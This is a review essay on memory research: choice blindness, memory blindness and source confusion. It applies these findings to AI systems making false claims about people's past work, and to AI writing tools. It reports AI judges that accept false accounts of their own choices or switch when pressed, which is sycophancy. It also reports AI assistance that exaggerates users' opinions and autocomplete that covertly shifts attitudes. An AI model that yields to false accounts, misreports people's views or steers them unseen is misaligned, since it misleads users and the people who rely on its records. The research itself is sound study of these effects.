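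These results apply when an AI tells someone "you wrote this" about a real text that someone else wrote. A person who edited the text might remember working on it and accept that they wrote all of it. Because they did write some of it, the mistake is harder to notice.

### The generation effect and "it had to be you"

Two other findings suggest that people should be fairly good at rejecting work they did not do. The generation effect, people's better memory for what they produced themselves, appeared throughout the experiments by Hollins and colleagues. In one experiment, people had to write down everything that came to mind while trying to remember only their partner's answers. On average, they produced 41 of their own 64 answers and 35 of their partner's 64.

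In the "it had to be you" effect, people who wrongly recognise a new item that nobody produced credit it to the other person more often than to themselves, apparently because they don't remember thinking of it. Hollins and colleagues found a similar effect in recall. New words came to mind about equally often whether people were trying to remember their own answers or their partner's, but people accepted more of the new words as their partner's.

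If this carries over to real work, someone who reads a sentence that an AI made up may find it familiar and still say "that must have been Priya". They would then avoid claiming the sentence but falsely believe that Priya wrote it. However, in work by Marsh, Landau and Hicks that Hollins and colleagues review, people credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed other people's ideas. Someone checking an AI's account of their work might likewise disown a sentence they wrote but no longer remember writing.

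The protection probably depends on having someone else to credit. Marsh and his colleagues tested people in groups, where most ideas came from somebody else, so "not mine" was the better guess for anyone who wasn't sure. As participants' own share of the ideas went up, they credited fewer of their own ideas to others and claimed more of other people's. Someone who wrote a report alone has nobody else to credit, so if a made-up sentence attributed to that report seems familiar, the obvious conclusion is that they wrote it. Hollins and colleagues found a bias towards crediting the partner even in pairs who had contributed equally, so the number of other contributors isn't the whole explanation, but their participants still had a partner to credit.

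Hollins and colleagues describe an experiment in which people credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed others' ideas, when nobody had developed the ideas further. When they had improved the ideas, they did the opposite. Other research has found that people overestimate their overall share of joint work, including spouses for housework and supervisors and students for a thesis. A person checking an AI's statement that "you led the drafting" has to judge their share of the whole project, which is a different task from judging who wrote one sentence.

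### From a word list to a report

The parts of a report written over several weeks share a theme, like the words in a DRM list. Most other features differ, and some of these differences make false memories more likely while others make them less likely.

| Feature | Word list | Report written over weeks | Likely effect on acceptance of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | A second and a half per word | Days of deciding and rewriting | Lower |
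| Reasons | None needed | Often a reason for each main decision | Lower |
| False item | The word the list most strongly suggests | A plausible claim, though often not the most obvious one | Lower |
| Delay before the test | Minutes | Months or years | Higher, relative to true claims |
| Rejected alternatives | None | Drafts, dropped options and colleagues' suggestions | Higher |
| Form of the question | A neutral choice between old and new | A statement that the person did it | Higher |

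Roediger and McDermott argued that their results should worry people more because they came from a laboratory. Their participants were students, practised at memorising, who knew that a test was coming and took it within the hour. People may well make more errors when they have no reason to memorise anything. This is a fair point about delay and attention, but in the first experiment the researchers mostly used lists that had produced the most errors for Deese, and each lure was the one word that every word on the list was associated with. A language model will sometimes invent a detail that fits somebody's work equally well, but there is no reason to expect this every time.

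The 84% figure for lures is therefore better treated as an extreme than as a forecast. Zindulka and colleagues found a figure of 39% for whole texts on familiar topics, which is between the 21% for weakly related words and the 84% for lures. This is roughly what one would expect for texts that share a topic with the person's work but weren't designed to mislead them.

Effort is probably the biggest advantage that real work has over a word list, but people don't spread it evenly. Someone who spent four days on a report's recommendation and ten minutes on its paragraph about training costs would be much easier to mislead with a false claim about the costs.

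The turn-taking experiments leave out much of how people write together in offices. Researchers whose work The Psychologist describes noted that people outside the laboratory rarely take turns producing solutions. Colleagues and assistants work on the same paragraphs, often several times, without separate turns. This is closer to Perfect and Stark's improvement condition than to Brown and Murphy's original task. Error rates for authorship of heavily edited text could therefore be well above 3% to 9%, particularly when the edits are months old and the other contributor was a machine that wrote in the same style.

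## Experiments that show people altered versions of their own answers

In most of the experiments described so far, people answered a neutral question, such as whether a word was old or new. An AI that tells someone "you approved this" supplies the answer. Researchers who study choice blindness also supply an answer, but a false one. They ask people to choose between options or fill in a questionnaire, secretly replace a choice or answer, and present the replacement as the person's own. Choice blindness is the failure to notice the change.

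Participants usually see the false version within seconds or minutes of answering, when they should still remember what they chose. Someone reading an AI's statement about a decision from last spring has a much weaker memory to check it against. But participants have no reason to expect a trick and haven't been asked to check anything, while someone reading an AI's statement about their own work often knows that the AI might be wrong.

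### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but for three of these, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

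Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, as they happened. At the end, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Counting these later claims, participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Participants with unlimited time to choose did slightly better, but even with dissimilar faces they noticed at most 27% of the swaps as they happened.

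Participants were as confident and detailed when explaining choices they hadn't made as when explaining choices they had. Some cited features found only in the face in front of them, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features found only in the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn.

A person's good explanation for a decision therefore doesn't show that they made it. If an AI falsely tells a manager that they approved a change, and the manager replies "yes, because the tests had passed", the manager may have only just thought of that reason.

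Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. The 13% thus measures how often people notice a false version without looking for one, and people who try to check a claim should do better.

### Moral and political answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used questions that people care about more than which of two strangers is more attractive. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper came away and uncovered reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to have agreed that the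 government should permit it. The experimenter asked participants to read the statement aloud, summed up their position and asked them to explain it.

Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once and 47% in total, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their rating had been a 1 or a 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better than others at noticing.

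*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment with political questions, run shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. The researchers altered an average of 6.8 out of 12 answers for each of 113 people, enough to make the sheet favour the coalition that the person opposed. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of participants accepted a total score that placed them on the opposing side. Their voting intentions then moved towards the false score by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 2 millimetres among 47 people whose answers the researchers had not altered. Politically engaged people were just as likely to miss the changes.

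About half of those who ignored the false score cited their ideology or how they had voted before. They probably couldn't have recited their answers to all twelve questions, but they knew a fact about themselves that the score contradicted. People can likewise reject an AI's claim about their past work when it conflicts with something they have always done, though this only works if they are right that they have always done it.

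The effect on voting doesn't always appear. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) found no change in voting intentions. Participants also expressed less confidence in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback made people see themselves, at least for the moment, as more open to the competing candidate. The paper suggests that people infer what they must have been thinking from their own survey answers. People usually have good reason to trust a form they filled in five minutes ago, which is why a false record can be so persuasive.

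### Memory blindness

Someone who accepts an altered opinion may have changed their mind, but that can't explain why someone accepts an altered fact, such as whether a thief wore a green jacket. Memory blindness is when people fail to notice a change to their own report of a memory and later remember the event as the changed report describes it. Kevin Cochran, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues introduced the term in 2016, after two online experiments with witnesses to staged crimes.

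*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes an experiment in which 180 students watched a three-minute slideshow of someone stealing a woman's wallet. They then answered ten questions on 15-point scales. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer*, the scale for the colour of the thief's jacket was a row of 15 colour swatches. Before the students reviewed the answers, Cochran moved three of the answers by four points. Half of the students believed they were reading their own answers, and half believed the answers were another participant's. All of the students then answered the same questions again, and their answers shifted towards the altered ones.

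The shift was larger when students believed that the answers were another person's. Cochran had predicted this, because people can compare an altered version of their own report with what they remember reporting, but can't do so with a stranger's report. Bücken and colleagues suggested instead that people might have less reason to suspect a claim that seems to come from themselves. On this evidence, people may find "you said the jacket was blue" somewhat easier to resist than "the jacket was blue".

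In the second experiment in *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018), people watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of a line-up of six photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different photograph and said it was the one they had chosen, and more than half failed to notice. When they saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the swap picked someone new, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. Just over half of this 54% picked the man in the false photograph. About three in ten of those who missed the swap therefore identified him because a researcher had told them they had already chosen him.

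Both experiments took place online, so nobody had to contradict a researcher face to face. However, the first had no strict measure of which changes people had noticed.

### The film and the stickers

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) tried to fill that gap in *Self-delivered misinformation*. Their 54 volunteers, mostly students at Lund University in Sweden, each watched a four-minute film of two men kidnapping a woman from a bus stop. They then rated 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses", by marking a 96-millimetre line that ran from "disagree" through "uncertain" to "agree".

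Participants marked their answers on removable stickers. While a participant worked on the second page, one experimenter peeled the sticker off the first and filled in the scale underneath, imitating the participant's style of marking but changing an answer. The experimenter then did the same with the second page while a colleague chatted to the participant. The experimenters altered three of each person's answers, by an average of 56 millimetres. They altered the answers to one set of three statements for half of the participants and to another set for the other half, so each group provided a comparison for the other.

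The colleague then said aloud what the participant had supposedly answered to ten of the statements and asked the participant to describe and justify what they had seen. Participants corrected 61% of the 161 alterations and accepted 39%. Large alterations were easier to catch than small ones. Only 28% of the participants corrected all three alterations.

Most people who corrected an answer blamed themselves, saying they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. Only eight of the 54 suspected tampering, five of them not until the questions at the end. In the Swedish political survey, only one person out of 113 did. Stille and colleagues found that correcting one answer did not make people more likely to correct the next, perhaps because they thought the mistake had been theirs. In an office, people who react like this would correct the AI's error without telling anyone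 the AI had made it, and they might trust its next statement just as much.

The corrections weren't fully accurate either. Only 17% of the new marks matched the original exactly, while 64% had moved towards the altered answer, by a small distance on average. Some of this drift may have occurred because anyone repeating a mark near the end of a line has more room to err towards the middle than towards the end. But a false claim may also shift the answers of people who reject it. If an AI tells a manager who asked for a two-month delay that they asked for a year, the manager might firmly reply that it was only three months.

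Finally, participants answered 15 questions about the film with "yes", "no", "don't know" or a few words of their own. The researchers left out the eight people who had suspected something and two statements that people had read in more than one way, then compared the final answers with the first ones.

| Statements on the first questionnaire | Later answer moved towards the alteration | Later answer changed in some other way |
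|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted the alteration | 68% | 2% |
| Not altered | Does not apply | 19% |

Several things could have widened the gap between 70% and 19%. People probably accepted alterations most often where they had been unsure, and they would have been more likely to change those answers anyway. A move from "no" to "don't know" also counted as a move towards an altered "yes", so some of the 68% had only become less certain. The last questionnaire came straight after the discussion, so some people may have repeated what they had just defended.

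Stille and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this wish to be consistent, although all but three participants had contradicted at least one of their supposed answers during the discussion. The line-up experiment also avoids the first problem, because it compared everyone who received a false photograph, whether or not they noticed, with people who received none. A significantly larger share of those given a false photograph changed their choice. It seems safe to conclude that accepting a false version of one's own report changes what one says next, but the evidence that the original memory has gone is weaker.

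Two criminal cases in *(Choice) Blind Justice* suggest that something similar can happen outside the laboratory. In one, the police asked a badly wounded witness leading questions in hospital until she identified a man as the gunman. She later had no memory of the interview, but after reviewing her answers she came to believe them, and told the court that she had always known it was him. The man was convicted in 2005, and the prosecution dropped the charges in 2014. In the other case, an investigator persuaded a murder suspect's former wife to tell the suspect, falsely, that he had confessed to her years earlier. He denied it at first, but months later he agreed that he had confessed, though he said he could not remember doing so. Nobody can say exactly what caused either change, and both people were under far more pressure than someone reading an AI's summary.

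### Annotators and AI judges

The swap experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* is the one closest to everyday work with AI. Its 50 participants were annotators, people who compare AI responses so that developers can train models on their preferences. Each annotator chose the better response in 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, the next page showed the rejected response as the annotator's choice, with a question about why it was better. The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

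Their explanations show that many of them still remembered something about the response they had chosen. In 34.5% of the swaps, the annotator was shown the other response but praised features of the one they had originally chosen. In 21% they praised the response on the screen, and in 35.5% they wrote something too vague to classify, such as that the response was good. AI raters classified the explanations, with manual checks. Nine annotators never objected to a swap but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed and kept quiet.

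The experiment also tested fifteen AI models as judges. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The next message calmly thanked it for preferring the response it had rejected. Nine of the models accepted this false account in 1.5% of cases or fewer, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

Each model's first answer was still part of the text it was processing, so the test resembled asking a person about an email that is open in front of them. The annotators could see only the false version, so the results don't show that most of these models remembered their choices better than the annotators did. Because people and models differ in many other ways, this isn't a controlled test of what a record adds. But it does suggest why comparing a claim with a record is so much easier than comparing it with a memory. With a record, the original and the false version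 are both in view, and one only has to see that they differ.

Having a record to check was not always enough for the models to catch a false account. In a further test, they gave only the letter of their choice, without reasons, and could still check that letter afterwards. Six models continued to catch nearly every false account, but four others accepted significantly more of them, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. If people behave similarly, a log that contains only "approved" will be easier to overlook or misread than one that also includes the reason.

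When the message named the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model still switched in 91% of cases. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often. People checking an AI's claim about their own work can presumably also give way, even with the right email open, for instance when a manager insists that the AI's version is correct.

### When people do notice

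Some experiments have produced far less choice blindness. In one, researchers asked people how often they had broken rules, for example by shoplifting or cheating in an exam, and then changed two answers by two points on a four-point scale, so that "never" might become "sometimes". Stille and colleagues report that people missed about 10% of the changes, while Cochran and colleagues give a figure of about 15%. Someone who has never shoplifted can tell that "sometimes" is wrong without remembering what they wrote. The experimenter also took the questionnaires out of the room for ten minutes, which may have made people suspicious.

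When the researchers waited a week before presenting the altered answers, people missed 36% of them. The delay probably weakened people's memory of what they had reported, since the facts about their past had not changed. An AI's false claim that someone did something disgraceful should still be easier to catch than a false claim about routine work.

Results for line-ups vary widely. In a field study, people who chatted to two strangers in a city centre and then picked them out from photographs missed 41% of the swaps. When the same researchers used films of staged crimes, people missed either none or 6% of the swaps. A day later, only two out of 37 people made a different choice, and neither chose the person in the false photograph. Yet more than half of the people who viewed Cochran's online line-up missed the swap. Nobody has fully explained these differences, and Stille and colleagues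 were surprised that their participants did worse than those in the field study.

People don't necessarily notice a swap more often when their choice matters. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, asked 87 teenagers to choose between pairs of objects, including classroom chairs. Half of them believed that their headmaster would use the answers to decide what to buy. That half noticed a swapped chair 11% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. A similar comparison with younger children gave inconsistent results.

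| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Share of changes people missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Aligning to Illusions* | Preferred AI response | 91% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Preferred face | 87% at the time, at least 74% after questioning |
| Hall and colleagues | Political answers | 78% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral answers | 59% at the time, 53% after questioning |
| Stille and colleagues | Details of a film | 39% |
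| Rule-breaking study | Own past misconduct | 10–15% the same day, 36% after a week |
| Line-ups after films of crimes | Person identified | 0–6% |

People who missed a change accepted a false statement about themselves, so the share who missed it is a false-alarm rate. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, each false-alarm rate also sets an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. A "yes" from the film's viewers could favour a claim by a factor of at most 2.6. The limit is 1.1 for the annotators and 17 for the line-ups with a miss rate of 6%. An organisation could not apply any one of these numbers to its own staff, especially as the miss rate for line-ups alone ranged from zero to more than half. The highest miss rates in the table are for preferences between unfamiliar faces or texts. People missed far fewer changes to reports of their own misconduct, at least on the same day, and fewest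 of all in the line-ups after films of crimes.

### Lost and unconsulted memories

A person who accepts a false version of their own answer may have forgotten the real one, or may remember it but never compare it with the false one. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

In one experiment, 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces looked, from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, the computer showed the face again with the rating beside it. For ten of the faces, it also asked the participant to explain the rating, and three of those ten displayed ratings had been changed by three points. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 alterations, or about 41%. They then filled in personality questionnaires. Afterwards, the researchers told them that some of the displayed ratings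 had been false, without saying which, and asked them to recall their original ratings.

Participants recalled their exact rating for 46% of the altered faces and 46% of the unaltered ones. They gave the false rating only 3% of the time. Allowing for an error of one point, 85% of their answers for altered faces matched the original rating and about 10% matched the false one. People recalled the exact rating 43% of the time when they had missed the alteration and 52% of the time when they had noticed it, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of those who were fooled still had a fairly good idea of their real answer. The false ratings did move people's answers for altered faces slightly further from the originals, in the direction of the change.

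One objection is that participants may have rated the faces afresh. Anyone with stable tastes would then come close to the original number without remembering it. Sagana and colleagues reply that in earlier experiments, people who chose a second time tended to drift towards the false version, which hardly happened here. The reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter. The objection also makes the result harder to apply to work, because someone who rereads an old proposal and decides they would approve it now still can't tell from that whether they approved it in March.

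Other results suggest that people often have a memory they don't use. Some people in the photograph experiment described their real choice without objecting to the false one, and a third of the annotators' explanations did the same. *Aligning to Illusions* cites recent pupil-size measurements that point to hidden awareness of some swaps. The clearest case may be the teenagers with the classroom chairs. About 10% noticed the swap at the time. A questionnaire then told them that some participants' choices had been altered, and asked whether they thought theirs had been and which ones. More than half correctly identified the chairs. Some had perhaps noticed earlier and said nothing, but others may have checked their memory only because they were asked.

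People who haven't checked their memory need a prompt to do so. The simplest is to ask for their own account before they see the AI's. They have to search their memory to answer "What did you decide about the March change?", but they can answer "You approved the March change, is that right?" without doing so. If they have already seen the claim, a colleague can tell them, if this is true, that some of the AI's statements about them are false, and then ask what really happened. Asking how sure they are is also useful, since Sagana and colleagues found that people who were more confident in a recalled rating were usually closer to the original.

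Pressing people to try harder or warning them about errors can't restore a lost memory. Pressure may only produce a plausible guess, and a warning may make them doubt true claims. The remedy is to check the AI's claims against a record that someone made at the time and that the AI did not write. The record has to be independent because people in these experiments trusted the altered questionnaires for the same reason, that they looked like records.

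The open question also helps to tell the two situations apart. Someone who can describe the decision before seeing the claim probably has a memory to compare with it, while someone who says they don't know should go straight to the record. This is an inference from experiments with faces and questionnaires, since nobody seems to have tested it on AI statements about real work. Lost memories probably cause a larger share of failures for decisions made months or years ago than in hour-long experiments, so prompts should help less and records should matter more.

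The order of the questions matters because the first kind of failure can lead to the second. Someone who accepts an AI's false claim about their decision on Monday, when they could have rejected it, may by Friday remember the decision as the AI described it. Confirming the claim again on Friday would then add almost no evidence that it is true.

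## Experiments on text made with AI

In the experiments with altered answers, people had made the original choice or filled in the original form themselves. Someone who drafts with a chatbot may have supplied only a topic and an instruction, while the chatbot supplied the idea, the wording or both. If an AI later tells that person "you proposed this", they have less of their own work to remember, and the proposal may have been the chatbot's.

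### Ideas and sentences a week later

Zindulka and colleagues' experiment separated having an idea from putting it into words. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans or how students can fairly divide the work on a group essay. They entered five ideas of one to three words for each problem, and afterwards wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. Every participant therefore produced some solutions entirely alone, some entirely with the chatbot, and some with its help on only the idea or only the sentence.

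When the chatbot was switched on, participants could paste its text and delete parts of it, but the software stopped them from typing anything new. When the chatbot was off, they could type but not paste. This first session took 75 minutes on average.

About six days later, participants saw 60 sentences, each below the problem it addressed. Forty were their own, eight were unseen sentences about problems they had worked on, and twelve were about two problems that were new to them. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were of each answer. Only 18 of the 184 participants had guessed that the session would test their memory of the earlier work, so few are likely to have kept notes.

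Participants recognised 86.9% of their own sentences. They also accepted 39.2% of the unseen sentences on familiar topics and 18.2% of those on unfamiliar topics. The 39.2% is surprisingly high, given that each of those sentences contained a distinctive name. For example, one recommended "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp", a genetically modified seaweed that collects microplastics.

Having used a chatbot may be part of the reason. A few participants said afterwards that brand names or very technical terms had made them think a text was made with AI. Someone who thinks an odd product name came from the chatbot has a reason to accept the sentence, because they did use a chatbot and might have pasted anything. A person who wrote everything alone would find the kelp much harder to explain. If this is right, people who work with AI could be easier to convince of strange claims about their documents,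 as well as plausible ones. But the researchers didn't compare people who had used the chatbot with people who hadn't, so this is a guess.

The chatbot also made real work harder to recognise. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced alone and 88% of those they had produced entirely with the chatbot. Both estimates are higher than the overall figure of 86.9%, so the difference between them is more informative than their exact values. This difference suggests that people will more often deny true statements about their past work if they did it with an AI's help.

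### Who had the idea and who wrote the sentence

People were much worse at remembering where an idea came from than at recognising a sentence. The table gives the model's estimates for solutions that participants had recognised. Guessing would give 50%.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
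| With the chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, which is worse than chance. They claimed ideas that really were their own 92% of the time, so "yes, that was my idea" is weak evidence from someone who wrote the text. Perfect and Stark's participants made the same kind of mistake after improving other people's ideas, and the effort of developing an idea may explain both results.

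Participants also often made the opposite mistake. When they had thought of the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea 36% of the time. An employee who lets an AI assistant write up their idea could later mistake the idea for the assistant's.

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember sources better if they do both steps the same way, either alone or with AI. But the same figures could have another explanation. Participants saw the sentence again but not the original keywords, so they may have judged who wrote the sentence and assumed that the idea came from the same source. This would give the right answer when both came from one source and the wrong answer otherwise, even if participants remembered nothing about the idea. Memory probably contributed too, but the 79.3% for solutions made entirely with the chatbot may be a poor measure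 of how well people remembered where the ideas came from.

The researchers used a second model to separate remembering from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised a solution remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people had to guess, they favoured themselves for ideas, guessing "AI" 43% of the time, and the chatbot for sentences, guessing "AI" 60% of the time. The bias for sentences resembles the "it had to be you" effect, in which people credit a partner with things they don't remember producing. Someone who works alone may therefore treat a chatbot as that partner. The percentages are approximate because the model fits average behaviour better than the pattern of answers to individual items.

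### Confidence in the wrong answer

Confidence was a poor guide to whether people were right about whose idea it was, though it was of some use in the experiment with altered ratings of faces. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, average confidence was 80 out of 100, but only 37.7% of the answers were right. People were less than one point more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. For solutions people produced entirely alone, the difference was more than ten points.

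Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for sentences than for ideas. People were five to eleven points more confident in correct answers about sentences than in wrong ones, however they had worked. Someone checking an AI's statement could therefore give some weight to "I'm sure I wrote that sentence", but much less to "I'm sure that was my idea" if the person had worked with a chatbot.

At the end, participants estimated how many of their answers about sources had been right. On average, their estimates were 12% higher than their actual scores for ideas and 6% higher for sentences. These are ratios, so someone with 50 right answers out of 60 would typically have estimated 56 for ideas. The comparison is a little rough because the scores also counted correctly rejected unseen sentences, which the question didn't mention. The overconfidence was modest, but a bigger concern is that people's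 estimates for ideas had almost no relation to their actual scores (a correlation of 0.13, which could be due to chance). An organisation therefore couldn't identify the people who reliably remember which ideas were theirs by asking them how good their memory is.

The experiment was very different from office work. Each text was one sentence about a problem someone else had chosen, and people spent about 75 minutes on all forty. Weeks of work on a real report should leave stronger memories. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and had no information about the user, so it couldn't imitate anyone's style. An assistant that has read years of someone's emails could write sentences that are harder to tell from their own.

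It is hard to predict whether forced copying makes authorship easier or harder to remember. Pasting a sentence takes little effort, which should make it easy to forget. But pasting also keeps the chatbot's words separate from the user's, whereas most people who write with an AI edit its sentences until they mix the two. The low scores for solutions that were partly the chatbot's suggest that this kind of editing would make authorship harder to judge, though nobody edited the chatbot's text in this experiment. Participants also couldn't consult a chat history, which many users can.

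Nobody in the experiment had a reason to lie, but at work, people may remember that an AI wrote something and still say they wrote it themselves. Zindulka and colleagues cite research on an "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but did not declare the AI as its author. A manager who hears "yes, I wrote that" can't tell whether the person is lying or misremembering.

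### Approving an AI's version of one's own opinion

People can also confirm an AI's text as it appears, before they have to remember it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI text people accept at that stage. In the main study, 1,501 adults in Britain each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from one of these answers, and the researchers asked the participant to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

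Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph, with any edits they had made, to the one they had written. They preferred their own in about 16% of cases and had no preference in the rest. Of those who preferred the AI's version, 52% said it was because it reflected their opinion better. They had already written a paragraph of their own, so convenience can't explain the preference.

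More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers compared how these readers saw each writer in the writer's own paragraph and in the edited AI version. They left out AI versions that the writer had liked less than their own. On a 100-point scale, writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with the AI, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative.

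The AI might have made readers' impressions of the writers more accurate, if the writers' own paragraphs had expressed their views badly. To check this, Röttger and colleagues compared the impressions with what the writers had said about themselves. They found that the AI had made strangers' impressions less accurate, even though many writers felt that its version was closer to their opinion.

In the study condition most relevant to statements about past work, the AI model received only a writer's rating of a proposal, such as 80 out of 100. It had to write a paragraph for that person without knowing their reasons, so it had to make some up. Writers had listed their real reasons a few minutes earlier, yet they edited fewer than 30% of these paragraphs and preferred more than half of them to their own.

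Readers' impressions shifted most in this condition, by an average of 10.5 points across the 20 qualities they rated on a 100-point scale. The shift was almost as large (10.2) when the model received the writer's list of reasons, so the list did little to make the text sound like the writer. The shift fell to 6.0 when the model was told to improve the writer's whole paragraph, and to 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it.

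This is not a false-alarm rate, because Röttger and colleagues asked whether a paragraph reflected the writer's opinion, and a person can honestly adopt a reason that somebody else thought of. Someone can agree that "the scheme would cost too much" is a fair argument without claiming to have made it. This becomes a problem when the approved paragraph is the only record left. An assistant that reads it six months later could correctly report that the person had approved it, but incorrectly report that cost was why they opposed the scheme. The person would then have to reject a reason they had once accepted as their own. No one has tested how often people would succeed, but the experiments on memory blindness suggest that many would remember the AI's reason.

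### Failing to notice and deciding not to mind

Most writers told the researchers that they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. They rated the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. Röttger and colleagues considered two explanations for why people still approved text that made them seem more extreme. The writers may not have noticed the change or known that it could happen, or they may have known and accepted it in exchange for better prose.

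The difference matters to anyone who relies on a person's approval. A tool that points out changes could help people who fail to notice them. People who notice the changes but put up with them will approve the text anyway, so their approval means only that they found it good enough.

In a second study, 669 new writers did the same task, and most of them saw a warning. One version said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another mentioned only welcome effects, such as clearer writing, and a third mentioned both. Writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. No version had a reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of AI's effects is unlikely to explain the writers' choices.

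That conclusion is sound for ignorance of the general risk, but weaker for failure to notice a particular change, because the warnings didn't show writers where their own paragraph had become more extreme. Someone can believe that AI exaggerates and still read an exaggerated sentence as accurate. Only 154 to 185 writers received each warning, so the study could also have missed a small effect.

A third study gives better evidence for the trade-off. Each of its 769 writers again gave opinions on three proposals. For one proposal, the researchers had the AI model produce several paragraphs and used a scoring system to choose one whose stance was predicted to come across much like the writer's own. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, from 7.4 for paragraphs produced in the usual way. But writers preferred the chosen paragraph to their own in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% for the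 usual kind. The chosen paragraphs also made writers seem less confident and less clear than the usual ones did, and people liked seeming confident and clear. People seem to want the qualities that come with exaggeration, whether or not they notice the exaggeration.

Participants in all three studies were paid a small amount to write about subjects picked for them. People would probably read more carefully before signing a contract or a medical record. The choice of political opinions also matters because an opinion, unlike a false date or amount, has no correct version to check it against.

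### Warnings about biased suggestions

Some writing tools suggest the next few words as a person types, which makes the person's text harder to separate from the machine's. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the biased tool held opinions closer to the side it favoured. Most of them were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them.

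According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, suggestions that appeared while people were writing influenced them more than similar material they read as ordinary text. Writing with the arguments therefore seems to add to the effect of seeing them, as improving another person's idea did in Perfect and Stark's experiments.

In one of the two experiments, the researchers warned some people about the bias in the AI's suggestions before they started writing and others right afterwards. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that neither warning reduced the change in attitudes, and that most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

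Warnings seem to work less well here than for false memories of events, where telling people that they had received false information roughly halved its effect. But people have to respond to the two kinds of warning differently. Someone who learns that there was no car can remove it from their account of a robbery, while someone who learns that their writing tool favoured one side may still find its arguments convincing, and no fact requires them to change their mind. So the failure of warnings about bias doesn't show that a warning about an invented sentence would also fail. It does suggest that people won't reliably recover what they thought before they used the tool.

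A smaller study of film reviews suggests that people are least likely to notice bias in an AI's suggestions when they share it. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), some people wrote with a system that favoured positive phrases and others with one that favoured negative phrases. Those whose opinion of the film closely matched the system's bias didn't notice the bias until the researchers told them, while those whose opinion differed did. One writer thought the system was negative because it knew the film was bad. Another started out thinking a film was not so bad, became more critical while writing, and later said the review would have been more positive without the suggestions.

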